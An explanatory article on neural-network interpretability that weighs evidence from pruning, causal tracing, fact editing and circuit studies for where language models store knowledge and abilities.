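Signs also have a technical advantage over sizes, because the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network can change any weight's size but never its sign. The advantage doesn't extend to every part of a transformer. In a gated MLP, reversing the signs of a hidden unit's up-projection and down-projection weights together doesn't change the output.

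### Does learning mainly adjust existing connections?

According to Neuroscience News' *Learning Depends on Refining Existing Neural Connections*, a 2026 study suggests that learning works mainly by adjusting the strength of existing connections, not by expanding or rearranging the network. The study, *NLP models: Capacity per weight—capacity per label* by Yanir Harel, Ido Kanter and colleagues, was published in Physica A and is mainly about how to measure a network's capacity.

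Harel and colleagues trained BERT-type language models on small subsets of Wikipedia and then on FewRel, a text-classification task. *Tiny language models* (2025) used a similar set-up, with a six-layer BERT and 64 classes. Harel and colleagues pruned each model as far as they could without reducing its accuracy. Models trained on more data were more accurate, but the fraction of weights they could lose stayed about the same. In simpler simulated networks, those with more possible outputs could lose a smaller fraction of their connections.

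This is evidence that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily require a larger share of the weights. The datasets contained a similar number of tokens, which probably means distinct tokens, so it is less clear whether this holds when the extra data also adds many new words.

The experiment can't show that adjusting connections is better than adding them, because the architecture was fixed and the models couldn't add any. An equal fraction also doesn't mean that the important connections were the same. Suppose two networks with 100 connections can each lose 60. The first might need connections 1 to 40 and the second connections 61 to 100, so the connections could be completely reorganized without changing the fraction. A test for reorganization would have to compare which connections survive and allow for the possibility that several different sets work. The networks with random weights also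 show that learning can succeed entirely by choosing connections. The suggestion that brains learn in the same way is an analogy, since the study didn't measure brains.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not show which weights are best to change when editing that fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts by causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores the activations of one part at a time to see which restorations bring back the correct answer. The results gave essentially no indication of which MLP layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

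The capital-cities network shows how this can happen. Someone could make it answer "Tokyo" for France by changing connection a, or by leaving a alone and adding a later connection that detects questions about France and reverses the answer. Only the first edit changes the weight that stored the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can control an answer, but not that they stored it beforehand. Causal tracing has a different limit because it finds where information passes through the model's activations, which may be some distance from the weights that supplied it.

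### Localization claims that hold up

The best-supported claims are narrower than "the ability is stored here". For example, Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two in each of the other three models, carry much of the signal for whether a statement is true. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the models' average preference for the correct verdict by 53–57%.

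Several features make this more convincing than a single deletion. The two statements in each pair were nearly identical, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect. The neurons supported the correct verdict for both true and false statements. The pattern appeared in four separately trained models, and the effect grew with the size of the change to the signal.

But the experiment behind the 53–57% figure inserted evidence for the wrong verdict as well as removing evidence for the right one. If the response is roughly linear, setting the neurons to the neutral midpoint would have had only about half the effect. Even with the signal reversed, the models still favoured the correct verdict on average, so these neurons aren't strictly necessary. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for where the models carry much of a verdict, but these neurons can't contain all the facts needed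 to judge the statements, so the knowledge behind the verdict must come from elsewhere.

For the names task, the evidence covers both necessity and sufficiency. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads of GPT-2 small and held the backup heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. The margin then fell sharply, which shows that the backups were doing the repair. Adding them to the known circuit also reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The backup heads therefore belong in the explanation, although about half of the gap remains.

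A small set of connections can pass a test of sufficiency for a task without being specific to that task. For example, the AlexNet circuits for single categories shared nearly all of the first layer, so a connection in the circuit for one breed of dog may be just as important for recognizing teapots.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing nested brackets is also well supported, because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail on very long lists. This result supports a claim about how the model counts brackets, which the sizes of its weights could not have done.
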